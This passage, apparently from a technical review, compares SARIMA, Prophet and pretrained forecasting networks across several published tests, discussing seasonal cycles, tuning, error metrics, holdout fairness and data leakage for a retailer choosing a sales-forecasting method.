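SARIMA's results need similar caution. For tablets in the spring, the search chose a model with no seasonal terms, and it still beat Prophet. For toys, the search chose a model that forecasts last year's sales plus a correction for the latest week, which is close to a seasonal naive forecast. The thesis doesn't include a seasonal naive baseline, so we can't tell whether the correction improved the forecast.

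### Last place among 25 methods

Prophet did worst in the test with the most cutoffs, in which Islam and Mohammed compared 25 forecasting methods on data from individual customers of a marketplace. It ranked last, with a mean RMSSE of 1.231, against 1.100 for a seasonal naive forecast. It beat the marketplace's production method in only 43% of the cases where it could produce a forecast.

Prophet's average rank was 18.02 and the seasonal naive forecast's was 17.71, which is too close to tell them apart. Prophet was therefore no better than repeating last year's figures for these customers.

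The rest of the ranking suggests why. The five methods at the bottom all build a yearly pattern into their forecasts, while a three-month weighted average with no seasonal component came seventh. Prophet's yearly curve probably repeats one-off peaks in a customer's spending, as reusing last year's figures does.

None of the 25 methods was an ARIMA model, so this ranking can't show that SARIMA is better than Prophet. An automatic ARIMA search might have avoided fitting seasonal terms that the data don't support, because it can leave them out. Automatic exponential smoothing, which has often scored close to ARIMA in other tests, came 14th with a score of 0.879. It is reasonable to guess that ARIMA would have ranked nearby, but this ranking can't confirm it.

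### Why the results disagree

The biggest reason the comparisons disagree is that their data sets have different numbers of seasonal cycles. A standard SARIMA model has one season length, so on daily data it can model the weekly or the yearly cycle, but not both. The table omits the test by Shapiro and Panvelwala because of doubts about its data.

| Comparison | Cycles in the data | Cycles the ARIMA model could use | Lower error |
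|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Letham | week, year | one at most | Prophet |
| Debnath and colleagues | week, year | one at most | Prophet |
| *Comparing SARIMA and Prophet Models for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* | day, week, year | one at most | Prophet |
| Nixtla | day, week | day | ARIMA |
| *Orbit*, weekly data | year | one at most | SARIMA |
| *Orbit*, daily data | week, year | one at most | SARIMA |
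| Nascimento | year | year | mixed |

In all three of Prophet's clear wins, the data had more cycles than SARIMA could use. Nixtla's data did too, but a missing cycle does much less harm over 48 hours than over a year, because the latest values show roughly where the series stands over the next two days. Uber's daily food-delivery data are an exception, since SARIMA won there with one cycle.

SARIMA's disadvantage is partly due to how the testers set it up, because its extra predictors can include the same yearly sine and cosine waves that Prophet uses. Neither Debnath and colleagues nor Shapiro and Panvelwala report trying this. Their comparisons show that a model with a yearly curve beats one without it, but not that Prophet is generally better than SARIMA.

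A monthly sales series has only one cycle, the year, which SARIMA can represent directly. Prophet's main advantage in these comparisons therefore disappears for the retailer with 60 months of data. None of the head-to-head tests described here used monthly data, so their results don't directly apply to that retailer.

These tests offer little support for two other reasons people give for choosing Prophet, its handling of holidays and of missing values. Holiday terms made almost no difference to forecasts of electricity demand. In Nascimento's tests, they improved forecasts in some cases and made them much worse in others. Nascimento's thesis couldn't test how well Prophet handles missing data because its series had no gaps. A retailer with gaps in its records may still prefer Prophet for convenience.

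The effect of tuning is harder to isolate. Prophet won with default settings in Facebook's comparison but lost in Nixtla's after 80 trials per series, while an untuned SARIMA won all four of Uber's comparisons. Choosing the right seasonal cycles seems to matter more than searching over the remaining settings. Two earlier studies that Nascimento reviews suggest that the type of series also matters. Ensafi and others found that Prophet with holidays beat SARIMA on furniture sales, which peak at the end of the year, while Menculini and others found that ARIMA did much better than Prophet on food prices.

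The number of cuts matters because the winner can change from one season to the next, as it did for tablets and toys. If Nascimento had tested only the spring, SARIMA would have ranked first for two of the three products. If the test had covered only the end of the year, Prophet would have ranked first for all three by RMSE. Debnath and colleagues used a single holdout, but it at least covers a full year, so it can't favour a model that is good in just one season.

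For toys at the end of the year, Prophet had the lower RMSE but SARIMA had the lower MAPE. Prophet's forecasts were almost 49,000 units a week too high on average because it forecast too much in the quieter weeks. SARIMA did better in those weeks but missed the late-December peak, which has the most weight in RMSE. SMAPE penalizes forecasts that are too high less than MAPE does, so it would probably show a smaller lead for SARIMA. In Debnath and colleagues' table, Prophet beats linear regression on SMAPE but loses to it on MAPE, MAE and RMSE, though the differences in SMAPE and MAPE are tiny.

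### Where pretrained models stand

Pretrained forecasting networks now beat Prophet in the best test available, and they are usually ahead of ARIMA by a smaller margin. Islam and Mohammed included six of them and did no further training on the marketplace's data:

| Model | Place among 25 | Mean RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 3 | 0.831 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 4 | 0.833 |
| FlowState | 6 | 0.842 |
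| Chronos-2 | 8 | 0.852 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 15 | 0.880 |
| Chronos T5-Large | 20 | 0.962 |
| Prophet | 25 | 1.231 |

All six beat Prophet by a wide margin. Chronos-2 ranks well above the two earlier Chronos models. But the three-month weighted average scored 0.850, slightly better than Chronos-2, so a pretrained network does not always beat a very simple method on irregular data.

The evidence against ARIMA comes from two tests. In Ebrahim and colleagues' M4 test, TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 had a SMAPE about 5% below automatic ARIMA's. In Neupane's electricity test, Chronos-2 was ahead at a one-day horizon. A retailer might gain about as much from choosing better cuts or removing one bad product as from a 5% improvement in SMAPE.

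Of these tests, only Nascimento's thesis compares SARIMA, Prophet and pretrained models on the same sales data. A pretrained model had the lowest RMSE in five of the six cases, either Nixtla's TimeGPT-1 or Moirai, an earlier version of the model in the table above. But the comparison is unfair to SARIMA and Prophet, whose settings were chosen without using the holdout. Nascimento chose Moirai's settings from 60 combinations by their RMSE on the holdout itself, and picked the amount of extra training for TimeGPT-1 in the same way. Even so, Moirai's MAPE on toys at the end of the year was 34.5%, against 12.4% for SARIMA.

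Public data also raises the possibility of leakage, since a pretrained model may have seen the test data in training. Islam and Mohammed can't rule this out for their rerun on Walmart's sales data, though a damped form of exponential smoothing still narrowly beat TimesFM and FlowState on individual items. A retailer's own sales records are private, so a pretrained model almost certainly hasn't seen them. That makes it easy to add a pretrained model to a backtest of SARIMA and Prophet as a third candidate, with the same cuts, the same holdouts and settings fixed in advance.
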